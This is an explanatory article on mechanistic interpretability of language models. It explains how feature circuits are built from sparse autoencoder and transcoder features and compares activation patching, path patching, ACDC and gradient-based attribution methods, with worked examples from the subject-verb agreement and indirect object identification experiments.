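# Feature circuits: tracing a language model's output through its internal features, compared with activation patching and attribution

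## What a feature circuit is and what question it answers

A feature circuit is a graph of part of the computation inside a language model. It runs from the words of a prompt, through internal features that a person can often name (such as "plural noun" or "the state of Texas"), to the next word the model produces. Researchers use these graphs in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks, roughly as a programmer might work back from a compiled program to readable source code. Nobody writes a language model's algorithm by hand. Training sets the model's weights, often billions of numbers, so researchers have to work out afterwards what procedure the weights carry out.

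### From a prompt to a score for the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which can be words, fragments of words or special characters, and looks up a vector of numbers for each one, the token's embedding. From then on the model keeps a running vector at each token position, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. A layer consists of an attention block followed by an MLP block (short for "multi-layer perceptron"), so the stream after layer i is

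rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + attnᵢ + mlpᵢ

where r₀ is the embedding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer writes stays there until a later layer writes something that cancels it. Layer 20 can therefore read directly what layer 2 wrote, and this is why the arrows in a circuit often skip over many layers.

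Attention blocks move information from one token position to another. Each block has several attention heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs to the stream independently. For position i, a head's output is

hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Wₒ Wᵥ xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the vector the head reads at position j. The attention weights Aᵢⱼ determine how much the head draws on each position up to and including the current one. The product of the two matrices Wₒ and Wᵥ determines what the head copies from those positions and in which direction it writes the result. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable. Researchers can therefore trace what a head copied while taking its attention weights as given, as they do in the most widely used kind of feature circuit graph.

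An MLP block works within a single position and is made up of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the incoming vector's entries, applies a nonlinear function to the sum, and adds the result to the stream along a fixed direction. A block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, which are used to choose the next token.

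### Intermediate steps

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". It could have reached the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or memorised it from a similar sentence in its training data, and the output would be the same. A feature circuit is meant to answer the question of which intermediate steps led from this prompt to this output.

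Two older questions are closely related to this one. The first is which input words mattered. For the Dallas prompt, a good method would presumably pick out "Dallas" and "capital" whether the model had memorised the answer or worked it out in two steps, because both depend on the same words. The second is where in the model a behaviour is located. A researcher might disable one MLP block at the "Dallas" position, find that the model no longer gives the right answer, and conclude that the block matters. This result doesn't show whether the block was retrieving the state, the city's size or something else. Much of the interpretability work before 2024 addressed this second question, for instance by linking certain attention heads to learning from context or certain MLP blocks to the recall of facts.

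Each step in a feature circuit has an identifiable meaning. The graph that Lindsey and colleagues drew for the Dallas prompt contains a group of features for Texas, which lies between the features for Dallas and those that promote the word "Austin". It also contains a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so both accounts were partly right in this case, which neither of the older methods would have shown.

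### Why not neurons or whole layers?

The units of such a graph could be parts that the architecture already supplies, such as whole layers or attention heads, which are easy to handle. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) consider these too coarse, because a large component plays many unrelated roles across different texts, so an arrow from one layer to another conveys very little.

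Neurons are much finer units, but many are hard to interpret. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked whether some subtle likeness between cats and cars might explain this and found none. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Such neurons make circuits harder to trace. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, which can't be examined separately.

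The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature in this sense is a direction in activation space, and it need not line up with any one neuron. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, so any further directions must overlap with others, and reading off one feature then picks up traces of those it overlaps with. This interference stays low when features are sparse, meaning that each is active on few inputs, because overlapping features are then seldom active together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data, in one case with five features and two dimensions, and varied the sparsity to see when a network would store more features than it has dimensions.

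The smallest case has two features and one dimension, where neither feature is ever negative. The network can write one feature onto the positive half of a line and the other onto the negative half. A nonlinear readout that keeps only one sign recovers each feature except when both are active at once, which becomes rarer as the features become sparser. A purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the theory in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

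Most work on feature circuits has started from the premise that superposition explains polysemantic neurons, which would make directions the natural units and require a method to find them before anyone can draw a circuit. That premise is now in dispute. Shi and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, even in models with capacity to spare, if feature directions are at right angles to each other but rotated away from the neuron axes. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a real trained model. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, cite a more radical proposal by Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, that much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons generalising across patterns that are in fact related. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026),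 in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, built circuits from ordinary neurons that were as small as circuits of learned features and reproduced the model's behaviour as well. So the case for features cannot depend on neuron circuits always being unmanageably large.

### Splitting an activation into features

The first tool that researchers used widely for finding feature directions in language models is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small network, trained separately from the language model, that rewrites one activation vector x as a sum of a few active features plus a remainder. In the notation of Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*,

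x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a direction of length one that is the same for every input. The number fᵢ(x) measures how strongly feature i is active on this input, and for most features it is zero. The vector b is a constant offset, and ε(x) is the error, the part of x that the other terms don't reproduce. Training penalizes both the size of the error and the total activity of the features, and the second penalty keeps the number of active features small. For Pythia-70M, a small open model, Marks and colleagues trained SAEs with 64 times as many features as the activation vector has dimensions.

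Their errors came to between 1 and 15 percent of the variance in x, which was too much to ignore, so they kept ε(x) in the equation. With the error included, the right-hand side equals x exactly and can replace it without changing anything the model does. A researcher can then treat the features and the error as parts of the model's computation and measure the effect of each. This does not guarantee that the features are the ones the model uses. A wide dictionary supplies many candidate directions, as Shi and colleagues observe, and their role in the network still has to be tested.

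Unlike an SAE, a transcoder learns to approximate an MLP block's output from the block's input. It uses few active features. These features can replace the block's neurons, which makes the direct influence of one feature on another simple to calculate.

### Nodes and edges in a two-word example

Marks and colleagues illustrate their method with a very small pair of prompts, "The teacher" and "The teachers". English grammar calls for "is" after the first and "are" after the second. To turn the model's preference into one number, they use the output measure

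m(x) = log P("are" | x) − log P("is" | x)

If the model gave "is" a probability of 4 percent and "are" 1 percent after "The teacher", m would be about −1.39. If the two probabilities were swapped after "The teachers", m would be about +1.39. Softmax divides every token's score by the same total, and the total cancels in the subtraction, so m also equals the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".

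A node in the graph is one feature at one token position. For example, a feature for plural nouns at "teachers" is one node, and the same feature at "The" is another. The errors also get nodes, so the graph includes the part of the computation that the features don't explain.

Activation patching tests how much a node matters by running the model on "The teacher", overwriting that node with its value on "The teachers", and measuring how far m moves towards the plural. An edge is an arrow from an earlier node to a later one, weighted by how strongly the first influences the second. The full graph is enormous. A circuit is a small subgraph that keeps the nodes and edges with large effects and is supposed to account for the behaviour. In a feature circuit, the nodes are features, plus error nodes for what the features don't capture. The term covers circuits built from SAE features as well as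 attribution graphs, which use transcoder features and describe a single prompt.

The circuit for "The teachers" might be a short chain from a feature that detects a plural subject, to a feature that promotes plural verbs, to m. The circuit that Marks and colleagues found for longer sentences, such as "The athlete that the managers like", contains such a path. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) lists three things any minimal agreement circuit has to do: recognise and store the subject's number, carry it to the position just before the verb, and favour the matching verb form. "The teachers" doesn't need the second step, because the subject is the last token. In a longer phrase such as "The keys to the cabinet", the number has to move from "keys" to "cabinet", which is singular, and only attention can move it.

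The choice of prompt pair also limits what the circuit can contain. Both prompts lead the model to predict a verb, and the features responsible for that presumably have similar values in both runs. Replacing one of these features' values with its value from the other run therefore changes almost nothing, so the feature is left out of the graph, however much the model relies on it. The measure m compares only "are" with "is", so it would not show whether the model gave "said" a higher probability than either. A circuit found this way explains why the model favored the plural over the singular, which is only part of why it produced the word it did.

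### Origins

The idea of a circuit comes from work on vision models. In March 2020 Olah and colleagues defined it as a computational subgraph of a neural network, made of features and the weighted connections between them. They showed that in InceptionV1 simple line and curve detectors combine into better curve detectors, which in turn feed detectors for circles and spirals. Elhage and colleagues extended this work to transformers in December 2021, but only to toy models with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, because they had found MLP blocks much harder to understand than attention. In 2022 and 2023 other groups traced circuits in complete language models, using attention heads and other whole components as nodes. Kevin Wang and colleagues did this largely by hand, and Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search with ACDC, a method that tests which connections can be cut without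 much changing a chosen behaviour. Marks and colleagues replaced whole components with SAE features in March 2024, and Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues built circuits from transcoders the same year. Attribution graphs followed in March 2025, when Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published the method and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model then in commercial use.

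## Measuring how much an internal part affects the output

To decide which of a model's internal parts belong in a circuit, researchers need to measure how much changing each part's activation would change the output. The same measurements apply to attention heads, MLP blocks, neurons and learned features.

### Activation patching

Activation patching measures the effect directly. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the question of which MLP blocks lead a model to complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The procedure has five steps:

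1. Choose a prompt that shows the behaviour and a contrasting prompt, here "The Louvre is in". The two should have the same number of tokens, so that their positions line up.
2. Choose an output measure m, such as the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".
3. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and save its activations.
4. Run the model on the original prompt, overwrite one activation with its saved value, and let the model recompute everything after it.
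5. Record how much m has changed, then repeat step 4 for the next part.

The change in m is the part's indirect effect. If a is the part's value on the original prompt x, and a′ its value on the contrasting prompt, then

IE = m(x, with a replaced by a′) − m(x)

Suppose m is 4 on the Colosseum prompt and −4 on the Louvre prompt, and overwriting the output of one MLP block lowers m from 4 to 1. The block's indirect effect is −3, which is three eighths of the difference in m between the prompts. The effect is called "indirect" because the change of prompt affects the output through the block. It includes every path from the block to the logits, whether direct or through later layers.

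Heimersheim and Nanda call this direction of patching noising. It finds parts that are necessary for the model's answer. In denoising, the researcher runs the model on the contrasting prompt and restores one activation from the original, to find parts that are enough to bring the answer back. The two directions can give different results. Suppose a later part C produces the answer only when two earlier parts, A and B, both carry the right signal. Noising either one breaks the answer, so noising finds both, but denoising A alone does nothing because B still carries the wrong signal. If C requires the right signal from only one of them, noising A alone does nothing, but denoising either one restores the answer, so denoising finds both.

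### Contrast prompts, output measures and replacement values

Patching finds only the parts that respond to what differs between the two prompts, such as whether the noun is singular or plural in "The teacher" and "The teachers". With a different contrast prompt, it can find quite different parts. If the contrast prompt is the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", the largest effects should come from parts that represent the text's language. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" should identify the parts that determine which fact about the building to retrieve.

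Experiments on indirect object identification (IOI) show how large the difference can be. In this task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, has three heads called Name Movers that copy the right name to the output. Zhang and Nanda (2023) tried to find these heads by patching one head at a time in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. When they changed only the second "John", they detected at most one of the three. When they changed the two names at the start of the sentence, they found all three with nearly every variant of the method.

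The results also depend on how the output is measured. Probabilities depend on logits exponentially, so a part that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Using probability can also hide parts that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's set-ups, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the contrasting run. No patch could lower that average by more than 0.03, and one of the two heads known to suppress the right name went undetected. Both were detected using the logit difference. Most circuit work uses this measure because it cancels out anything that raises the logits of all names equally. However, the contrasting run usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that merely damages the model and flattens its output will look helpful. A third measure, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,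 compares the whole output distribution before and after the patch. It picks up changes in either direction, including many unrelated to the task.

A researcher also has to choose what replaces the overwritten activation. Zero ablation sets it to zero, which is simple but arbitrary, since later layers may rely on the part's usual average. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zeros gave noisy results in GPT-2 small and used mean ablation instead. This replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of prompts, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. Ordinary IOI sentences all contain a repeated name, so averaging over them would have kept the information that a name was repeated. The team instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, and only within the same sentence template to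 preserve the grammar. Using the value from one contrasting prompt, as in the five steps above, has the advantage that the model actually produces that value on some input.

Measurements can be misleading when they use values that the model never produces. Some early studies made the contrasting run by adding random noise to the embeddings of the key words. Zhang and Nanda found that the Name Movers place an average attention weight of 0.58 on the right name in ordinary IOI prompts. Under noise, they placed 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other, so the noise had disrupted how the heads normally work as well as removing information. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family, noise produced peaks in the middle MLP layers two to five times as high as word replacement did. Zhang and Nanda did not conclude that the noise results were illusory, and replacement gave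 the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks. But even a realistic value can create an unnatural state when it is the only one swapped, because the rest of the model still reflects the other prompt.

### Path patching

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream, so the result doesn't distinguish a head that writes to the output directly from one that acts through a later head. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate the two. To measure how a head h affects a later receiver, such as the input that determines where a Name Mover head attends, they use four forward passes. The first two record activations on the original and the contrasting prompt. The third sets h to its value from the contrasting prompt, holds all other heads at their original values, and records the receiver's resulting value. The fourth runs the original prompt with only the receiver set to that value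 and recomputes the later layers. The first two passes can be reused for every choice of h, so testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes at most about 290 passes for each receiver and prompt pair.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits in this way. They first found the Name Movers, then a group of heads that steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name (the S-Inhibition Heads), and then the heads that detect the repetition. The finished circuit has 26 heads.

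Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, adapted the method to test explanations. The researcher lists the paths thought to matter, feeds all other paths a different input, and measures how much the output changes. They tried this in a two-layer model on induction heads, which continue a sequence that has already occurred in the text. The simplest account of how these heads work explained only 28 percent of their effect. Allowing some additional short paths raised this to 49 percent.

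### What single patches leave out

As with the disabled MLP block at "Dallas", these effects don't show what a part represents. Wang and colleagues used path patching to find that three heads strongly raise the correct name's logit, but they needed other experiments to conclude that these heads copy names. They looked at where the heads attended, then passed name tokens through each head's weights. The same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. The labels in a feature circuit also have to come from separate evidence.

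A part can contribute to the output even if removing it has little effect, because other parts may compensate. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads took over the copying. These backup heads do little copying while the Name Movers are intact. Heimersheim and Nanda cite another study in which backups made up for about 70 percent of the lost effect. The remaining 30 percent would often still be visible in a sweep, but it understates the original part's contribution.

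There is a further difficulty when someone adds up or reuses effects that were measured one at a time. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask whether a head that moves the logit difference by 0.5 would still do so after an earlier head had changed. Summarise the earlier head's output as a number a, normally a₀, and the later head's as b, and suppose that b follows the rule b = ka + c whenever the model recomputes it. Now imagine that the output also depends on the term

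(a − a₀)(b − ka − c)

If we patch only the later head, a stays at a₀ and the first factor is zero. If we patch only the earlier head, b follows its rule and the second factor is zero. We therefore have to patch both heads together to detect the term, even if it is large.

Real models don't follow such a rule exactly, so single patches rarely miss an interaction completely, but they can be very insensitive to it. In 171 of 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, an interaction of this form would have shown up more than ten times as strongly, in mean square, under joint patching as under single patching. Kadu and colleagues then tested one connection in the IOI circuit. With a Name Mover's output held fixed, changing an S-Inhibition Head altered the Name Mover's effect by a median of 2.6 percent of its typical size, so the single-head measurement was a good guide here. They treat the result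 as exploratory, and it covers only one connection in a small model.

### ACDC

Tracing a circuit by hand takes many patching experiments. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduces ACDC, an algorithm that automates them. ACDC starts with the full graph of attention heads and MLP blocks and works from the output back to the input. At each node, it takes the incoming edges one by one, replaces what the edge carries with its value from a contrasting prompt, and measures the KL divergence between the resulting output distribution and the full model's. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, ACDC permanently deletes the edge, so a higher τ leaves a smaller circuit.

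GPT-2 small has 158 nodes and roughly 32,000 edges at this level of detail, according to the count used in *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026). One ACDC run therefore needs up to 32,000 evaluations, each over a whole set of prompts, and trying another threshold requires a new run. When completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year was the task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

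ACDC was less dependable elsewhere. The results varied with the output measure and the threshold, and in one case with the order in which ACDC tested the edges. On IOI, it needed very small thresholds to recover the heads that suppress the right answer. Repeated runs also produce different circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, with three runs per condition. The circuits differed in their edges, but edges found on one set of inputs worked on the others, and the researchers found no reliable sign that the circuits computed different things. When two edges are interchangeable, the algorithm has to keep one, and small differences in the data can determine which. An ACDC circuit is therefore better read as one of several adequate subgraphs.

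### Estimating the effects from gradients

Exact patching soon requires too much compute as the units get smaller. A 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, involves 2.7 billion neuron activations (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*), and patching would need a separate forward pass for each one.

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, replaces all these runs with one linear estimate:

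IE ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇m(a)

The gradient ∇m(a) is the rate at which m changes as the activation moves away from its value on the original prompt. Multiplying it by the change in the activation gives the effect that patching would have if m were linear in the activation. Two forward passes give a and a′ for every part of the model, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking parts by these estimates and then patching the top-ranked ones to confirm their effects. This removes false positives but still misses parts whose effects the estimate wrongly puts near zero.

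A one-line function can produce that failure. Let m(a) = max(0, 2a − 1), where a is 0 on the original prompt and 1 on the contrasting one. The true effect of changing a from 0 to 1 is m(1) − m(0) = 1. The function is flat at a = 0, so the gradient is 0 and attribution patching estimates an effect of 0. Starting from a = 1, it overestimates the size of the effect instead. The gradient there is 2, so the estimated effect of going back to 0 is −2, when the true effect is −1.

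Integrated gradients avoids relying on a single point. It averages the gradient over N points on the straight line from a to a′:

IE ≈ (a′ − a) · (1/N) Σₖ ∇m(a + tₖ(a′ − a))

If N = 10 and each tₖ is the midpoint of one of ten equal intervals between 0 and 1, the points are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The gradient is 0 at the five points below the bend at 0.5 and 2 at the five points above it, so the estimate is the average, 1, which matches the true effect. With so few points, their placement can change the estimate. If they were at 0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.9, only four would lie above the bend, and the estimate would be 0.8 (counting the gradient at the bend itself as 0).

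Marks and colleagues use ten points for their feature circuits. The method takes more computation than you would expect from its formula, because moving one activation along its line changes all the activations that depend on it. Two parts can share a run only if neither is downstream of the other, so the amount of computation grows with the depth of the model as well as with the number of points.

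The linear estimate also works for edges. In edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, the score of an edge from part u to part v is the change in u's output multiplied by the gradient of m with respect to v's input. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for the whole graph, where ACDC takes thousands. EAP-IG, by Michael Hanna and colleagues, combines it with integrated gradients:

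score(u → v) = (u′ − u) · (1/N) Σₖ gₖ

Here gₖ is the gradient of m with respect to v's input at the k-th of N points between the two prompts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) describe these points as lying on the line between the inputs, so each run covers all parts of the model at once. The number of runs therefore no longer grows with the model's depth.

### Repairing the estimate

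Kramár and colleagues traced many of attribution patching's misses to two causes. The first is saturated attention. When a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, the softmax that produces the weights is almost flat, much like the left half of the example function. Swapping in a different query or key vector (the vectors a head compares to set its attention weights) may shift the head's attention completely, even though the gradient-based estimate of the effect is close to zero. Their improved method, AtP*, computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after them. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two additional forward passes.

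The second cause is cancellation. Suppose a part raises m by 5 directly and lowers it by 4 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the linear estimate of the decrease is 5 instead of 4, the estimated total is 0 and the part disappears from the ranking. To reduce this problem, AtP* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In tests of AtP* on attention nodes in Pythia-12B, most of the improvement came from the attention fix.

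Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, place the main source of error further downstream. They measured how sharply m curves as an activation changes, and compared this with the curvature of the patched unit's own nonlinearity. The first was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor series:

IE ≈ δ · ∇m(a) + ½ δᵀHδ

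where δ = a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives of m. The size of the second term relative to the first also serves as a reliability score, so that a researcher can correct only the suspect estimates. Splitting the change into five steps, with a correction at each, cut the error by up to 82 percent on Llama-3.1-8B. At that scale, they report, integrated gradients would need about 25 GPU-days per task.

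The correction cannot help where the function is completely flat at the start. In the example above, the second derivative at a = 0 is also zero, so a single corrected step still gives 0. Zhang and Wang's error bounds assume a smooth function, which rules out a sharp bend, but a smooth curve that stays flat for long enough would cause the same error. Taking several steps helps because some of them start beyond the flat part.

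RelP, short for relevance patching, changes the function instead of sampling it more often. Jafari and colleagues and Arora and colleagues developed it in parallel. The forward pass stays as it was, but the backward pass treats certain quantities as constants fixed at their values on the current prompt:

- the attention weights
- the scale by which a normalisation layer divides its input
- the gate σ(x) in SiLU, an activation function that computes x · σ(x)

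With the gate frozen, SiLU becomes multiplication by a constant. Its slope times its input then gives exactly its output, which an ordinary gradient would not. Where the model multiplies two signals together, RelP also halves the gradient so as not to count their product twice. The estimate is

IE ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇m̃(a)

where m̃ is the output measure computed with these linear replacements. It needs one backward pass, where Arora and colleagues used ten for integrated gradients. The saving has a price. Because the attention weights stay fixed, a part gets no credit for changing where a head attends, although patching would count that effect in full. RelP therefore answers a slightly different question from patching, and a strong score from it still needs an intervention on the real model to confirm it.

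The methods compare as follows in cost for one pair of prompts:

| Method | Model runs needed |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | one forward pass per part, after recording the contrasting prompt |
| ACDC | one forward pass per edge, up to about 32,000 in GPT-2 small |
| Attribution patching | two forward passes and one backward, for all parts |
| AtP* | the same, plus under two forward passes and one backward pass per layer |
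| Integrated gradients on activations | N forward and backward passes for each group of parts that don't depend on one another |
| EAP-IG | N forward and backward passes for all edges, plus the recordings |
| RelP | two forward passes and one backward, for all parts |

The same gradient formulas can score the tokens of the prompt if *a* stands for an input token's embedding instead of an internal activation. This is called input attribution, and it was the original use of integrated gradients. Because it scores only the input, it does not identify any intermediate steps in the model's computation. EAP-IG also averages gradients along a line between inputs, but it scores connections inside the model.

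### Scoring a whole circuit

Once the scores have produced a candidate circuit, researchers test all of it at once by ablating everything else. Marks and colleagues and Arora and colleagues use mean ablation and compare four values of the output measure: m(M) for the full model, m(∅) with every node ablated, m(C) with only the circuit C left intact, and m(M∖C) with only the rest left intact. Then

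faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the full model and 0.5 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone reaches 3.3, its faithfulness is 2.8/3.5 = 0.8. If the rest of the model alone reaches 1.2, completeness is 0.7/3.5 = 0.2. The ideal values are 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name. The two scores don't have to add up to 1 as they do here. If the model has backup parts, both can be high, since the circuit and the rest can each do the task alone. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out heads that reduce the logit difference.

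Wang and colleagues defined faithfulness and completeness differently. They measured faithfulness as the gap between the model's logit difference and the circuit's. For the IOI circuit, this gap was 0.46, compared with the model's logit difference of 3.56. Their completeness test removes the same set of heads from the circuit and the full model, and requires their logit differences to stay close for every possible set. The IOI circuit passed with random sets, but a search for the worst case found sets for which the gap reached 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original logit difference. The circuit therefore still lacked something the model could use when those heads were removed.

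A faithfulness score also depends on what the test leaves intact. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected part, even those the search discarded. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the edges that ACDC had selected, measured accuracy fell by as much as 85 percentage points. Published scores are comparable only if the tests used the same kind of ablation, reference prompts and rule for which edges to keep.

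## Building a circuit from sparse autoencoder features

Marks and colleagues apply these measurements to SAE features instead of heads or blocks. They published the procedure in March 2024 with results from Pythia-70M, a six-layer model with 70 million parameters. The version they presented at the ICLR conference in April 2025 adds Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with more than two billion parameters. Both models are far smaller than the ones people use today, so these are early results, and most of the detail comes from Pythia-70M.

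### Features and errors as nodes

The procedure needs an SAE at every point where the circuit might have a node. For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues trained 19 SAEs, one for the token embeddings and three for each layer (at the attention block's output, the MLP block's output and the residual stream after the layer). Each SAE has 32,768 features, so there are more than 600,000 candidate nodes at every token position. Only a small fraction are active on any one token, on average between 3 and 215 per SAE.

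During a forward pass, the method rebuilds each activation x from its active features, the offset b and the error ε(x). A backward pass can then give the gradient of m with respect to each feature and each error.

Ordinary backpropagation would give every feature a gradient of zero. The error is defined as ε = x − x̂, where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x, so when a feature's activation changes x̂, ε changes by the same amount in the opposite direction and x̂ + ε stays equal to x. Marks and colleagues avoid this by treating ε as a constant in the backward pass. That alone would distort the gradients for earlier layers, whose influence also passes through the error, so they copy the gradient at this sum straight back to the original x.

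Each error becomes a single node, which in Pythia-70M holds a whole vector of 512 numbers that nobody can read as a concept.

### Selecting nodes and edges

For each pair of prompts, the researchers use integrated gradients to estimate every node's indirect effect on m. In a check against exact patching on 30 inputs, plain attribution patching was mostly accurate but underestimated effects in the first MLP block and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients came much closer to the exact values. The researchers then average each node's estimates over the prompts and keep the node if the average's absolute value is larger than a threshold, T_N, so a circuit can contain nodes that push the model towards the wrong verb.

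An edge runs from an earlier node u to a later node d. Its weight estimates how much u changes m by acting directly on d, without the help of any node in between:

score(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u′ − u)

The calculation has three steps:

1. Take the change in u between the two prompts, u′ − u.
2. Multiply it by the rate at which d responds to u while every node between them stays constant. This gives the change in d.
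3. Multiply that by the rate at which m responds to d, through all later paths.

Suppose u is a feature for plural subjects that rises by 2 when "teacher" becomes "teachers". If d, a feature that promotes plural verbs, rises by 0.5 for each unit of u, and m rises by 0.3 for each unit of d, the edge from u to d has a weight of 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3. Suppose u also activates a third feature in a layer between them, which in turn activates d. Holding the third feature constant excludes this indirect effect from the weight of the edge from u to d. The graph represents the indirect effect with two other edges, so including it here would count it twice.

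Edges whose weight exceeds a second threshold, T_E, stay in the circuit. For the Pythia circuits on longer sentences, the node threshold T_N was 0.1 and T_E was 0.01. Averaging over ten points improves the node estimates, but the edge formula evaluates both rates of change only at the original prompt, so the edge weights are probably less accurate.

### Averaging over examples

A circuit usually describes a set of prompts, and there are two ways to combine feature effects across them. If all the prompts follow one template, such as "The [noun] that the [noun] [verb]", the second token plays the same role in each, so Marks and colleagues average the effects at each position and count the same feature at two positions as two nodes. For ordinary text, where positions don't line up like this, they add up a feature's effects over all positions in each prompt and then average over prompts. Each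 feature then appears in the circuit once, and the graph no longer shows where in the text it acted.

Averaging can hide important features in both cases. A feature that raises m on half the prompts and lowers it on the other half can average to zero, and a feature that has a large effect on only a few prompts can fall below the threshold. How much this matters depends on how much the model's computation varies between examples. On Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani found that feature circuits were more consistent than neuron circuits on five of six tasks, but far less consistent than circuits of whole heads and blocks.

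### A variant for single prompts

Many behaviours have no natural contrasting prompt. It isn't obvious, for instance, what to contrast with a biography of a nurse. For these cases the contrasting value a′ is simply zero, and the indirect effect becomes

IE = m(x, with a set to 0) − m(x)

Zero is a less arbitrary replacement value for a feature than for an attention head, since most features are zero on most inputs. Setting a feature to zero tests what the model would do if the feature were inactive. If features are set to zero, any active feature that affects m can enter the circuit, including those that a contrasting pair of prompts would leave out because both prompts share them.

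### The subject-verb agreement test

Marks and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of sentence, adapted from earlier work by Matthew Finlayson and others. The prompts in each pair differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and the model has to choose between two forms of the verb.

| Sentence type | Example prompt | Verb forms |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is / are |
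| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes / like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has / have |

The last two types are harder because a second noun comes between the subject and its verb. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get them wrong whenever the two nouns differed in number.

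Marks and colleagues reported in 2024 that feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance on prompts not used to find the circuits. Neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were about 500 nodes for feature circuits and 50,000 for neuron circuits. Ablating only a few nodes in a feature circuit eliminated Pythia's performance on the task, while the same damage required ablating hundreds of neurons.

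These comparisons favor feature circuits in some respects. An error node represents 512 numbers and a neuron only one, so the node counts are not on the same scale. Marks and colleagues therefore also scored the feature circuits without error nodes. Removing the error nodes of the attention and MLP blocks did moderate harm. Removing those of the residual stream severely disrupted the model, and no number of features then restored full performance. The model's performance on agreement therefore depends partly on directions that the dictionaries missed. The comparisons also count any single entry of an activation vector as a neuron, including entries of the residual stream, and Arora and colleagues later found far smaller neuron circuits on the same benchmark.

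The scores also leave out the first third of each circuit, because features in the earliest layers tend to respond to particular words and the held-out prompts use different words.

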